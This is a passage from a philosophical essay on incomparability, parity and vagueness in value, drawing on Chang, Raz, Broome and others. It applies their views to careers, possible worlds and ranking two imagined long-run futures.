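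The account also sets very strict conditions for incomparability. We can easily think of people who have no preference between two careers, but it is much harder to show that they must not have one. Rabinowicz suggests that the most promising examples may be tragic choices, such as a mother having to decide which of her children to save. Preferring one child seems wrong, and so does indifference. Even there, he wonders whether the fault would be rational or moral.

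Many cases that Raz calls incomparable would count as parity on this account. If a person may choose either law or music for good reasons, as Raz thinks, she may presumably also prefer either. Raz and Chang would then disagree partly about what to call the same set of permissible preferences. But the account shows only that parity is coherent, and Rabinowicz says that he does not aim to defend Chang's arguments that there are real examples of it. Chang is sympathetic to his approach but does not want parity to depend on the theory behind it, which explains a thing's value by which attitudes toward it are fitting. Rabinowicz (2012) later conceded in *Value relations revisited* that his first version faced several objections, and he reinterpreted preference to avoid them.

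### Committing to an option

Chang thinks parity matters most for choice. A rational person chooses the better of two options, and may toss a coin if they are equally good. Chang thinks nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options, as her example of the piano judge was meant to show. But people do choose rationally between careers, homes and partners, which is one of her reasons for thinking that such options are on a par.

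Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. Some, which she calls given reasons, come from facts about the options, such as the security of a legal career or the excitement of philosophy. Others come from a person's own will, and she can create them by committing to something, such as a friend, a cause or learning the piano. Suppose someone's given reasons for law and for philosophy are on a par. If she commits to financial security, she gains a new reason to become a lawyer, and law may then be the career she has most reason to choose. Someone else in the same position might commit to the intellectual life and have most reason to become a philosopher.

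Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it later. Chang says that instead of committing, a person may "drift" into a career, perhaps because it is the safest or would please her parents. Drifting is rational, because both careers are permissible, but she has not made either of them her own.

Chang argues that if all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean discovering and obeying them. Some followers of Kant instead trace every reason to the will, which makes it hard to explain why people can't will themselves a reason to commit murder. Chang allows the will to create reasons only when the given reasons are on a par.

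However, a new reason created by commitment may not settle the choice. If a slightly higher salary leaves law and philosophy on a par, a weak commitment to law may do so too. Chang allows for this, saying only that a person may come to have most reason for one option, and that if her reasons are still on a par after she commits, she can create more. To settle the choice, a commitment must therefore carry more weight than a small improvement, and Chang does not say what gives it that weight.

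Raz also thinks that the will decides between incomparable options. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, he says, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if the desire was a reason, it should have counted in the original comparison, and that if it wasn't, bringing it in changes the choice. Her own account avoids this objection, because a commitment creates a reason that did not exist before. But Boot doubts that her view differs much from Raz's. In both accounts, reason permits either option and the will decides. He concludes that parity and incomparability have the same consequences for choice.

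Chang disputes this in *Parity, interval value, and choice*. She distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and argues that parity has a role in practical reasoning that incomparability cannot have. In *Hard Choices* she separates two ways in which an option can be "not worse": either reasoning has led to a conclusion about how the options compare, or it has led to no conclusion. The distinction is real, but Boot points out that a person choosing between two incomparable careers can still see that one pays better, that the other is pleasanter, and that neither is worse overall. She can deliberate in the same way as someone whose careers are on a par. If so, parity may explain why a choice is rational, but it does not help the person make it.

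### The two futures on a par

We could apply the chain to the Varied and Blissful futures by starting with a poor version of the Varied future, in which the art is bad, the friendships are shallow and the discoveries are trivial. The Blissful future is plainly better than that. We then improve the art, the friendships and the discoveries a little at a time until we reach the Varied future. If no small improvement can make the two futures incomparable, they are comparable, and if they are also unranked, they are on a par. The argument is no stronger here than for Mozart and Michelangelo. Someone who doubts that deep pleasure and friendship can be weighed against each other will say that comparability fails at some step in the chain.

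If the futures are on a par, though, they can be compared even though neither is better. Both are in the same neighbourhood of overall goodness, and a planner who chooses either one has not chosen a worse future. If they are incomparable, there is no fact about how good one is relative to the other, and on Chang's view the planner would be choosing without the guidance of reason. She may not treat the futures as interchangeable in either case. The Varied future with a better orchestra may still be on a par with the Blissful future, but it is better than the Varied future without one.

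Disagreement about the two futures looks different on Rabinowicz's account. A hedonist thinks that everyone ought to prefer the Blissful future, and if she is right, it is better. But if a well-informed person may reasonably prefer either, the futures are on a par, and two planners could work for different futures without either being mistaken about value.

Commitment is harder to carry over from careers to whole futures. A student who commits to law gains a reason to become a lawyer, and the life she is choosing is her own. A planner who commits to the Varied future may gain a reason to bring it about, but her commitment doesn't benefit the people who will live in it, so it doesn't make that future any better. It is also unclear whose commitment would count. Boot observes that individuals' choices between unranked options help to make them who they are, but that collective decisions usually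 lack the consensus and common will that this would require. A civilisation divided between the two futures has no single will with which to commit to either.

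## The view that the ranking is complete, but vague or unknown

Raz and Chang disagree about how a legal and a musical career compare, but both think the small-improvement argument shows that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. They think "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two careers can compare, and that one of the three always holds. On their view, a slight improvement to one career doesn't seem to make it better than the other because "better" is vague, or because nobody knows how the two careers compare.

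### Rankings that disagree about one pair

Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way as "bald": both have borderline cases that more information would not settle. He explains vagueness by *supervaluation*, a theory that Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975. On this theory, a vague word has several admissible precise meanings, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate.

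Suppose "better career" has only two sharpenings. As before, A is the legal career, B is the musical career, and A+ is the legal career with a slightly higher salary.

- The security ranking puts A+ first, then A, then B.
- The creativity ranking puts B first, then A+, then A.

Both rankings are complete and put A+ above A, so it is definitely true that A+ is better than A. They put A and B in opposite orders, so it is indeterminate which of those two is better. But each ranking puts one of them above the other, so "A is better or B is better" is definitely true, although neither half is definitely true. Broome accepts this odd result.

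Suppose there is also a tied ranking, on which A and B are equally good and A+ is better than both. The small-improvement argument has two crucial premises: that neither A nor B is better, and that A+ is not better than B. Only the tied ranking makes the first premise true, and only the creativity ranking makes the second true. Neither premise is definitely false, but their conjunction is, because no ranking makes both true. Dorr and colleagues think the argument goes wrong in this way. People notice that "A+ is better than B" is not definitely true and conclude too quickly that it is false.

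Rabinowicz's account of parity also uses several orderings that disagree about a pair, but his orderings are preferences that reason permits. When they disagree, neither thing is better than the other. Broome's orderings are candidate meanings of "better", so disagreement among them leaves it unsettled whether one thing is better than the other.

### The collapsing principle

In 1997 Broome argued that a comparison cannot be both vague and incomplete. His argument relied on the *collapsing principle*, which applies to any adjective with a comparative. In the case of "better", suppose that X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X. Then, according to the principle, Y is definitely better than X. The idea is that Y has the higher standing, because Y might be better and X certainly is not.

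Broome restates the principle in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, his chapter in a collection that Andersson and Herlitz edited. His example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a student in wartime France choosing between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Broome keeps staying fixed and imagines many versions of leaving, from a nearly hopeless journey to a safe one. The principle causes trouble if some versions in the middle are incomparable with staying.

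1. The safest journeys are definitely better than staying. The journeys in the incomparable zone are definitely neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Since "better" is vague, there should be borderline journeys between the incomparable zone and the definitely better ones. For these it is indeterminate whether leaving is better.
3. A borderline journey is better than any in the incomparable zone. Staying is definitely not better than those, so it is definitely not better than the borderline journey.
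4. By the collapsing principle, the borderline journey is definitely better than staying.
5. This contradicts the assumption that it was a borderline case. So the incomparable zone can have no borderline cases at its edge.

If there were an incomparable zone, some tiny gain in safety would have to turn a journey from incomparable with staying into definitely better. Broome thinks "better" is plainly vague, so he rejects the incomparable zone. On his view, every journey that seemed incomparable with staying is a borderline case of "better than staying".

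### Counterexamples to the principle

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, called the principle dubious. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gave the example that changed Broome's mind. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size, so all large countries are equally good, and all other countries are equally good. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. By the principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

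Dorr and colleagues imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze and might be heavier, so by the principle it is definitely heavier. It is also definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown combined, and might be lighter, so by the principle it is definitely lighter than the two combined. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd.

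Elson concludes that the collapsing principle is false if there are borderline cases and empty if there are none. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the principle conflicts with borderline cases but still finds it implausible.

These examples don't refute a weaker principle, which implies only that Y is definitely at least as good as X. France is definitely at least as good a destination as Ireland, and the statue is definitely at least as heavy as the original bronze. The weaker principle still rules out the incomparable zone. If a borderline journey is definitely at least as good as staying, but not definitely better, then on some sharpening the two are equally good. On that sharpening, every more dangerous journey is worse than staying, including those in the zone, which were supposed to be definitely not worse. Andersson and Herlitz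 defend the weaker principle. Carlson returned to the debate in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), and Broome agrees with him that there is no independent reason to accept the principle.

Broome points out that Elson's preference is contrived and suggests that the original principle may still hold in common cases. That is possible, but a principle with known exceptions can't prove that betterness has no gaps. Raz accepted both incomparability and vagueness, and Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) presents a formal model that allows both.

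### The student's two choices

Broome's later case does not depend on the collapsing principle. He first notes that the journeys in the middle improve gradually, so leaving should compare more and more favourably with staying. Vagueness explains this, because a safer journey is better than staying on every sharpening on which a more dangerous one is, and on some others too. If the journeys are all incomparable with staying, however, they all stand in the same relation to it, no matter how much they differ from one another. Broome admits that this is inconclusive, because a defender of incomparability might explain the improvement in some other way.

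His main argument concerns two choices on successive days. On the first day the student can stay or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous one. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one.

If both journeys are incomparable with staying, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say what went wrong. Broome considers several explanations. The student may have formed an intention to stay, but he is free to reconsider it. He may have committed himself to his mother in Chang's sense, but he may instead have drifted. Rabinowicz would say that because the student must prefer the safe journey to the dangerous one, he is not permitted to prefer both staying to the safe journey and the dangerous journey to staying. But the student may have changed his mind overnight.

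On Broome's view, he definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no answer to which choice was wrong. On any sharpening, the safe journey is either better than staying or not. If it is better, he chose wrongly on the first day. If it is not, staying is at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one, so he chose wrongly on the second day.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter in the same collection, Chang treats this result as an objection to vagueness. She imagines someone who chooses interior design over banking and later moves to a banking job just like the one they turned down, but without the bonus. Chang thinks this person need not have made a mistake, because people may change direction at hard choices, even at a loss. But Broome also thinks the student may change his mind on the second day. He adds only that the student then went wrong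 somewhere, and it is odd to deny this when the student knowingly passed up a strictly better journey.

### Settling a question by decree

In the same chapter Chang returns to her argument that an arbitrary decision can settle a borderline case of "bald" but not a hard case. Her example is a teacher who cannot rank two very different finger paintings. If the teacher arbitrarily declares that Timmy's is more beautiful than Tommy's, it is still an open question how they compare. Chang chooses a trivial case to answer opponents who attribute the open question to anxiety about high stakes.

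Dorr and colleagues reply that the same thing happens with "good career", which everyone agrees is vague. People who disagree about where to draw the line between good careers and others seem to disagree just as seriously as people who rank law and music differently. Chang thinks that drawing such a line may be arbitrary, but the reply is convincing. A student who wonders whether a badly paid musical career would still be a good one learns nothing if someone decrees that it would be. Questions of value may stay open after a decree whether or not the words in them are vague.

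Another argument for the vagueness view is that it needs fewer assumptions. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that this vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of hard cases without the collapsing principle. If he is right, those who add incomparability or a fourth relation must show why it is needed.

### A boundary that nobody can find

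*Epistemicists*, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, a single hair can make the difference between being bald and not bald, but we couldn't find out which hair by counting hairs or thinking about the word.

If hard cases are borderline cases of "better", and epistemicism is true, it naturally follows that every hard case has an answer. As the salary in the legal career rises, that career goes from worse than the musical one to better, with at most one salary at which the two are equally good. Nobody can know at what salary the ranking changes. On this view, a student who thinks that a small raise leaves the question open has confused not knowing the answer with there being no answer.

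Epistemicism does not strictly require this conclusion, because a band of salaries at which the careers are incomparable might itself have sharp, unknowable edges. Flanigan and Halstead (2018) nevertheless argue that epistemicists should think the options comparable. One of their reasons is that an incomparable band would rule out equality. If the careers were equally good at some salary, the legal career would be better or worse at every other salary, so there would be no band. We could therefore know that the careers are not equally good at any salary. Yet even a fully informed person may be unsure whether two careers, or two artists, are equally good.

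This is unlikely to persuade Raz, because the small-improvement argument is meant to show that the answer is "no". Chang objects more directly that it is hard to believe there is always an exact truth about whether one more dollar makes banking better than interior design. Dorr and colleagues answer that this is no stranger than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that is not good. Epistemicists already accept claims of that kind, but most other people do not. The argument also assumes that hard cases are borderline cases.

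### The grammar of "better"

Dorr and colleagues argue from language that the ranking is complete. According to their principle, *Comparability*, if two things are each at least as funny as themselves, then one of them is at least as funny as the other, and the same holds for any other adjective. The condition that each thing be at least as funny as itself excludes things to which the adjective does not apply, so the principle does not imply that songs can be ranked by hairiness.

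Part of their evidence is that certain inferences seem valid whatever the adjective. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the two papers were incomparable, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's and Kyle's would still not be better.

An opponent might reply that people who compare two papers take for granted that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with a sentence such as "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". This does not seem to take for granted that the papers are comparable, even when one is better written and the other more accurate. By contrast, "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a garage" takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari.

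Their other main argument starts from the principle that if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. Flanigan and Halstead use a similar principle. Suppose a legal career is incomparable with each of two musical careers that differ by $10 in salary. Suppose also that the better-paid musical career is good but the other is not. If the legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid musical career. If it is not good, the better-paid musical career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with at least one of the musical careers, which contradicts the first supposition.

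So no career can be incomparable with two others if one of them is good and the other is not. But the case for incomparability is just as strong near the line between good and not good as anywhere else. Similar principles hold for "very good" and "extremely good", so a defender of incomparability would have to accept more and more lines with no incomparability across them.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends incomparability against the arguments that use this principle. One way to reject the principle is to say that a good career is one better than some neutral standard. A career incomparable with the standard is then not good, but it might still be incomparable with a career slightly above the standard, which is good. This is consistent, but it means denying something most people would find obvious, that a good career is always better than one that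 is not good.

Dorr and colleagues also think that the small-improvement argument proves too much. A hiring committee might call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more class taught would have made one CV better. They suggest that people often use "equally good" loosely, then apply a stricter standard when someone mentions a small improvement. When philosophers describe hard cases, they hedge by saying that we "might claim" that neither thing is better, and Dorr and colleagues explain this as the way people talk about borderline cases.

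The linguistic case is strong evidence about the word "better", but it may be weaker evidence about choice. Dorr and colleagues think it possible that reason sometimes requires neither a preference for one of two things nor indifference between them. Rabinowicz would call that a gap in the ranking of value, so they reject his account of value. A defender of parity could reply that this concession lets her keep most of what she wanted to say about choosing a career. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that opponents may see these as reasons to reject it.

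### What each view implies for the two futures

On Broome's view, there may be no fixed answer to whether the Varied or the Blissful future is better. Some admissible rankings give pleasure enough weight to put the Blissful future first, and others put the Varied future first. More knowledge would not help, because the meaning of "better" does not settle the question. But all admissible rankings put the Varied future with the better orchestra above the one without it, and both inhabited futures above the barren one. If the two futures are on a par, it is definitely permissible for a planner to choose either, whereas if they are a borderline case, this is not definite.

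Planners could make the same mistake as the student. Suppose a civilisation turns down the Varied future with the better orchestra to pursue the Blissful future, and later gives up the Blissful future for the Varied future without the orchestra. On Broome's view, it has definitely chosen wrongly at some point. Chang's defence of changing direction is weaker here, because it rests on a person's freedom to shape her own life, and the people who lose the orchestra are not the ones who changed their minds.

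Epistemicists hold that there is a fact about how the two futures compare, but that we cannot know it. Either one future is better or the two are exactly equal, and giving one of them a better orchestra might change which of these is true. On this view, a planner may choose the worse future, and neither she nor anyone after her could find out.

Comparability implies that there is an answer to how two futures compare, if both can be assessed for goodness and "good" has the same meaning throughout. Dorr and colleagues say it is odd to compare a cup of coffee with a film because "good" changes its meaning with context, and people who compare whole futures may not have settled on one meaning either. Comparability does not imply that the answer is unknowable, so perhaps we just haven't found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers explain apparent incomparability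 in general by the limits of what people know. This is more plausible for futures than for careers, because nobody has lived in either future. But it can't be the whole explanation, since people who know both law and music well still find careers in them hard to rank.

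## Whether incomparable goods make incomparable worlds

Suppose a legal career and a musical career are unranked for a student. We need a further step to conclude that a world in which she becomes a lawyer is unranked with an otherwise similar world in which she becomes a clarinettist. Anyone who argues from careers to whole futures needs this step, whether they explain the lack of ranking by incomparability, as Raz does, or by parity, as Chang does.

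### Swapping one life for another

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, state a principle they call Incomparability Transmission. It applies to two outcomes that are identical except that one person has life a in the first and life b in the second. If a and b are incomparable in how good they are for that person, the outcomes are incomparable in how good they are overall. Tarsney and colleagues call any two unranked things incomparable, so the principle also covers lives that Chang would call on a par. They think betterness is complete, and they use the principle in a theorem about uncertain outcomes that counts against incomparability. But the principle is equally useful to someone who believes in unranked futures.

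Their example is Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Life a includes everything that matters about her life as an artist, and life b everything that matters about her life as a banker. If nobody else's life differs between the two worlds, it is hard to see what besides Patricia's own good could make one better, and her good favours neither. The principle should appeal to anyone who thinks we ought to compare outcomes from the standpoint of each person in them.

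It assumes that lives are *separable*, meaning that exchanging one life for another has the same effect on an outcome's value whatever the other lives are like. Suppose Patricia is an artist and her neighbour Peter could be either an artist or a banker. Someone who values equality might think it better for both to be artists, because their lives would then be equally good. Someone who values diversity might prefer Peter to be a banker, because the outcome would then contain two kinds of life. Tarsney and colleagues mention both views and reply that neither seriously weakens their theorem. But the views could matter a great deal for a ranking of futures. In a world with a million lawyers and no clarinettist, a clarinettist may add something that another lawyer would not, even if nobody ever hears her play.

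Two outcomes may be incomparable even if all the lives in them can be ranked. Someone might think that equality and total welfare both matter but that there is only a rough rate of exchange between them. She may then be unable to rank an outcome in which everyone in a group has a modestly good life against one in which half have excellent lives and half have mediocre ones. To cover such cases, Tarsney and colleagues define a *distribution* as a list of the lives that the members of a group have. Two distributions are *strongly incomparable* if replacing one with the other, in any group and with everything else fixed, always results in an outcome incomparable with the original.

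Assuming that all incomparable outcomes come from distributions of this kind would be strong, because we would have to be able to compare two outcomes by looking only at the people whose lives differ. But a little inequality in one town might be easier to accept if the rest of the world is equal. Tarsney and colleagues therefore assume only that some distributions are strongly incomparable, perhaps those with a very sharp trade-off.

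### Teresa's two careers

Philosophers of religion had already asked whether whole worlds can be incomparable. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so it resembles a whole future with the past added. Leibniz held that exactly one possible world is best, and many later writers have asked which world a perfect God would choose. In *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds*, Kraay (2008) says the standard debate considers three possibilities: one best world, an endless series of better and better worlds, or many worlds that nothing surpasses. For simplicity, he assumes that all worlds are comparable.

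William Mann challenged that assumption in 1991. He imagines Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a successful career in opera. She can't pursue either fully without harming the other, and Mann thinks neither is better. If the two were equally good, one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would make the operatic career better than the life of service, which he finds absurd.

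Grover (1998) summarises the rest of Mann's argument in *Incommensurability and the Best of All Possible Worlds*. The best possible world would have to be better than every other world, and therefore comparable with all of them. If someone in our world faces a choice between incomparable alternatives, our world is incomparable with the one in which she chooses differently. Some of us do face such choices, so ours is not the best possible world.

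This argument leaves open whether some other world is the best. A world in which nobody ever had to make a choice like Teresa's might be better than all the others. *God and Possible Worlds* (Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed) reports that Mann concludes there is no best world, but that conclusion needs a further argument. Kraay (2011), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World*, illustrates this with cars. A Ford Focus and a Chevy Aveo may be incomparable while a Toyota Matrix is better than both. He thinks that anyone who believes there is a world like the Toyota has to give reasons for it. For the Varied and Blissful futures, the obvious candidate is a third future that combines intense pleasure with friendship and discovery, if the available resources allow it.

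Grover objects that worlds need not be incomparable even if agents sometimes face incomparable options. Teresa's decision also changes the lives of the patients she would nurse and the audiences who would hear her. Even if neither career is better for her, one of the worlds may be better because of its effects on other people. Kraay extends the example only to worlds that are otherwise alike, but they can't be otherwise alike if some patients die without her care in one of them. Mann could reply that he meant to compare everything that depends on her choice. But then we are judging two large and complicated states of affairs, and it is less obvious that neither is better.

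Kraay and colleagues report two more of Grover's objections. The first is that two worlds might be comparable indirectly, through a third. But if the first world is better than the third, and the third is better than the second, then by transitivity the first is better than the second, so the two were comparable all along. A third world can only reveal a ranking that people had missed. Grover also thinks that our agonising over such choices suggests we believe the options are comparable. Chang could agree, since she counts options on a par as comparable. Evan Fales objected in 1994 that Mann relies too heavily on fallible human judgements, a worry that is more serious for worlds than for careers.

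### A perfect chooser without grounds

Kraay asks how a perfectly rational God could choose between incomparable worlds. He takes two assumptions from the theory of rational choice. The first is the Trichotomy Thesis, which rules out parity, and the second is *comparativism*, Chang's view that only a comparison of the options can justify a choice.

Following Bruce Langtry, Kraay sorts worlds into *hierarchies*, where two worlds are comparable if and only if they belong to the same hierarchy. Suppose there are two hierarchies, each with a single best world. God has a reason to prefer each best world to the others in its hierarchy, but no reason to prefer one best world to the other. Choosing between them would be groundless, and comparativism implies that a groundless choice is irrational. Kraay concludes that believers must either give up comparativism or explain how a being that chooses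 irrationally could still be perfect.

The problem is real but smaller than talk of hierarchies suggests. A barren world is worse than the best member of either hierarchy, so it is comparable with both, and worlds do not form the separate groups that the definition requires. A perfect chooser can still reject the barren world and any other world that is worse than one it could choose instead. Langtry similarly says that if at least one hierarchy has an unsurpassed member, meaning one that no other member is better than, God would choose an unsurpassed world over any world with a better one in its own hierarchy. He thinks God would settle for a world that was merely good enough only if every hierarchy rose without end. Kraay asks how an unsurpassed world could be a better choice than an incomparable world from another hierarchy. But Langtry's argument requires only that the rejected world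 is worse than some available alternative and the chosen one is not.

That still leaves God with several undominated worlds and no comparison by which to choose among them. Chang would reject Kraay's first assumption and say that such worlds may be on a par. Kraay doubts that parity would help God, though he gives no argument. Raz would reject Kraay's second assumption, as he does for the lawyer and the clarinettist.

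Penner (2014), in *Incommensurability, incomparability, and rational world-choice*, replies that incomparability would not make it irrational to choose a world. He argues that if God can't avoid choosing between incomparable worlds, the choice does not count against God's rationality. Kraay had objected that an earlier version of this reply begs the question by assuming that a perfectly rational chooser of worlds is possible, which is the point they dispute.

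Kraay's answer has some force in a debate about whether a perfect being could exist, but it doesn't apply to human planners, who clearly exist and have to choose, since doing nothing also leads to some future. If several futures are undominated, it would be harsh to call a planner irrational for bringing about one of them.

Kraay also describes a way for worlds to be incomparable that has no parallel among careers. Descartes seems to have thought that God's will determines what is good. If so, the standard of value could have been different, and two worlds with different standards could not be compared by either one. Future people may care about different things from us, but that would not change which standard is correct. A civilisation that came to despise friendship would not make friendship worthless, so changes in what people value do not make futures incomparable in Kraay's sense.

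### Goods that no option can include

Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis, who work in the natural-law tradition in ethics, whose best-known representative is Thomas Aquinas, reach a more sweeping conclusion. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), they hold that every rational action is ultimately for the sake of some *basic good*, such as life or knowledge. A basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason. They list seven categories of basic good and deny that human life has a single natural end.

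They use this account against consequentialism, the view that we should choose whatever option promises the most good. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990) argue in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)* that one option is unqualifiedly better than another only if it offers everything the other offers and more. In that case there is no reason to choose the other, and a person guided by reasons has no choice to make. So wherever there is a real choice between reasons, neither option is unqualifiedly better, and there is no greater good of the kind consequentialism requires.

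Boyle and colleagues accept that some states of affairs can be ranked, although their claim is sometimes understood as denying this. They agree that an option with all of another's benefits and some extra ones is better, and they think it sensible to discard the inferior option before deliberating further. They also allow that someone may choose the inferior option anyway because of an emotion.

Robert McKim and Peter Simpson object with the example of Jane, who can buy a second house or give the money to poor people abroad. They think she can judge that giving would do more good and still choose the house from a selfish point of view. Boyle and colleagues reply that Jane would then be choosing between two points of view with no common measure, and they believe every real choice is between options with no common measure. The house might bring family holidays and closer ties with her children,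 which giving the money away would not.

A simpler reply is to deny that the better option must include everything the worse one offers. The holidays can be a reason to buy the house and still count for less than the lives the money would save. If Jane bought the house, she would be acting on a reason, but a weaker one than her reason to save the lives. Boyle and colleagues ask how anyone could knowingly and rationally choose the lesser good, but this seems mysterious only if the greater good contains the lesser.

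Their standard would also leave almost every pair of futures unranked. The Varied future with the better orchestra would still be better than the one without it. But a future in which billions of people flourish might not be better than one in which two friends live alone on a small planet, because the first lacks that particular friendship. Few people who doubt that the Varied and Blissful futures can be ranked would accept this.

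### Differences that cancel out

Transmission is more modest, since it applies only when a single life changes. We can test it by changing two. Suppose Patricia is an artist and Peter a banker in one world, and they swap lives in a second. For each of them, the two lives are unranked. But both worlds contain an artist's life and a banker's life that are exactly as good in one world as in the other, so an impartial observer would say the worlds are equally good. Two unranked differences can therefore leave the worlds exactly equal, in which case a slight improvement to either life would make its world better.

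The philosopher Jacob Nebel, who defends completeness on linguistic grounds, published a stronger case in 2020, which Tarsney and colleagues discuss. Let a+ and b+ be slightly better versions of the two lives, and suppose neither a nor a+ is ranked against b or b+. Nebel compares (a, b) with (b+, a+).

1. (b+, a+) is better than (b, a), because each person has a better life in it.
2. (b, a) and (a, b) are equally good, because they contain the same lives and differ only in who has which.
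3. So (b+, a+) is better than (a, b), by transitivity.

Yet nobody has a better life in (b+, a+) than in (a, b). Patricia goes from a to b+ and Peter from b to a+, and in each case the two lives are unranked. Nebel uses this example to argue against the *person-affecting restriction*, the view that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Tarsney and colleagues agree.

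Someone could resist the second step by insisting that it matters who has which life. She might accept only that the comparison between two outcomes stays the same if we rearrange the people in both in the same way. She could then say that (a, b) and (b, a) are unranked. This view has some appeal when we know Patricia and Peter, but much less when we compare futures full of people who do not yet exist.

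Nebel's case is compatible with transmission. We can get from (a, b) to (b+, a+) by changing Patricia's life first and then Peter's, and transmission implies that the outcomes before and after each change are unranked. But being unranked is not transitive, so it doesn't follow that the first and last outcomes are unranked. The case does refute the broader principle that wholes remain unranked after any number of exchanges between unranked parts.

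Treating unranked differences as ties is just as wrong. Suppose one outcome is better than another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then (a+, a) is better than (a, b+), because Patricia gains and Peter's two lives are unranked. For similar reasons, (a, b+) is better than (b+, b), which is better than (b, a+), which is better than (a+, a), so the ranking is circular. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that such a rule must require the better outcome to be at least as good for everyone, rather than just worse for nobody.

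The same point applies to whole worlds. Some atheists argue that a single stubbed toe shows that the world could have been better, and so that no perfect God made it. In *Incommensurability, Slight Pains and God*, Luck (2014) considers how incomparability affects this argument. If two worlds can be unranked in some respect, the one with less pain may not be better overall, even if the other is better in no respect. Luck thinks incomparability may help Leibniz's side.

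Two futures could each contain planets A and B. In the first, A has rich, varied lives and B has blissful ones, and in the second these are swapped. The difference on each planet may be impossible to rank, but the futures as wholes are equally good. Two very large futures could differ in many such ways that cancel out.

In the original Varied and Blissful futures, by contrast, all the differences run in the same direction. Suppose, as on Rabinowicz's account, that several orderings of lives are permissible. Orderings that put a rich life above a blissful one favour the Varied future, since by their ranking everyone is better off in it, and the rest favour the Blissful future. The two futures are therefore unranked.

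That reasoning counts only how good each life is for the person who lives it, but a future's value may also depend on how its lives fit together. Kraay notes that a feature may stop making a world better past a certain point, or in certain combinations. If a billion nearly identical blissful lives add little to the first million, while a billion different rich lives each add something new, the Varied future could be better even though no single rich life is better than a blissful one. A hedonist would deny that repetition matters, but someone who thinks it does can consistently hold that futures can be ranked even when the individual lives in them cannot.

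### Unranked but close in value

Even where transmission holds, it may yield unranked worlds that hardly differ in value. Pruss (2024), in *Incommensurability in rational choice*, imagines a tyrant who will spare ten innocent people if you either eat a slice of delicious cake or listen to a short, beautiful song. If the cake and the song are unranked, then ten lives plus the cake and ten lives plus the song are unranked too. But nearly all the value of each option lies in the ten lives, and the two options are very close in value. Pruss calls them "noncomparable by a slight amount".

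The difference between unranked options can be as small as we like. Suppose the tyrant offers the ten lives plus a tiny chance of the cake, or the ten lives plus the same tiny chance of the song. Pruss thinks these options remain unranked however small the chance. But if the chance is only 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, adding a mint to one option makes it better than the other, because a mint is worth more than such a small chance of the song. A small improvement that settles a choice therefore doesn't prove that the options were equally good before. They may have been unranked, with a difference between them that mattered less than the improvement.

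Pruss says he is comparing reasons for choosing rather than pure values. He thinks that on values alone, a guaranteed mint might be unranked against even a negligible chance of a song, although it would be rational for a human being to take the mint. His example also assumes separability, meaning that adding the same ten lives to both sides doesn't change how the cake and the song compare. This is plausible here because the lives have nothing to do with cake or music.

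If Mann is right, Teresa chooses between two unranked worlds, but they may be like the tyrant's options. Both contain the same stars, the same history up to her decision and most of the same people afterwards. This pair could be enough to show that worlds have no complete ranking, but a planner who overlooked the difference between them would lose very little. The Varied and Blissful futures share much less, and no life in one has a close match in the other, so overlap alone can't make them close in value.

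## How large an improvement it takes to rank two futures

Because the Varied and Blissful futures overlap so little, a planner who cannot rank them needs another way to tell how much is at stake. She can ask how much the Blissful future would have to improve to be the better of the two. A slight improvement is not enough. If even a millionfold improvement were not enough, she would have very little guidance about the long-run future. If doubling were enough, gaps in the ranking would matter much less.

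### A range of exchange rates

Suppose that only friendship and pleasure matter, where friendship stands for everything the Varied future has and the Blissful future lacks. Someone with a complete ranking might hold that a unit of friendship is worth exactly 2 units of pleasure. Someone who finds any exact figure arbitrary may still think that the lowest reasonable figure is 1 and the highest is 4. For her, every rate from 1 to 4 is admissible, and one future is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every admissible rate. Lederman (2023) studies a model of this kind, which he calls Lines, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*.

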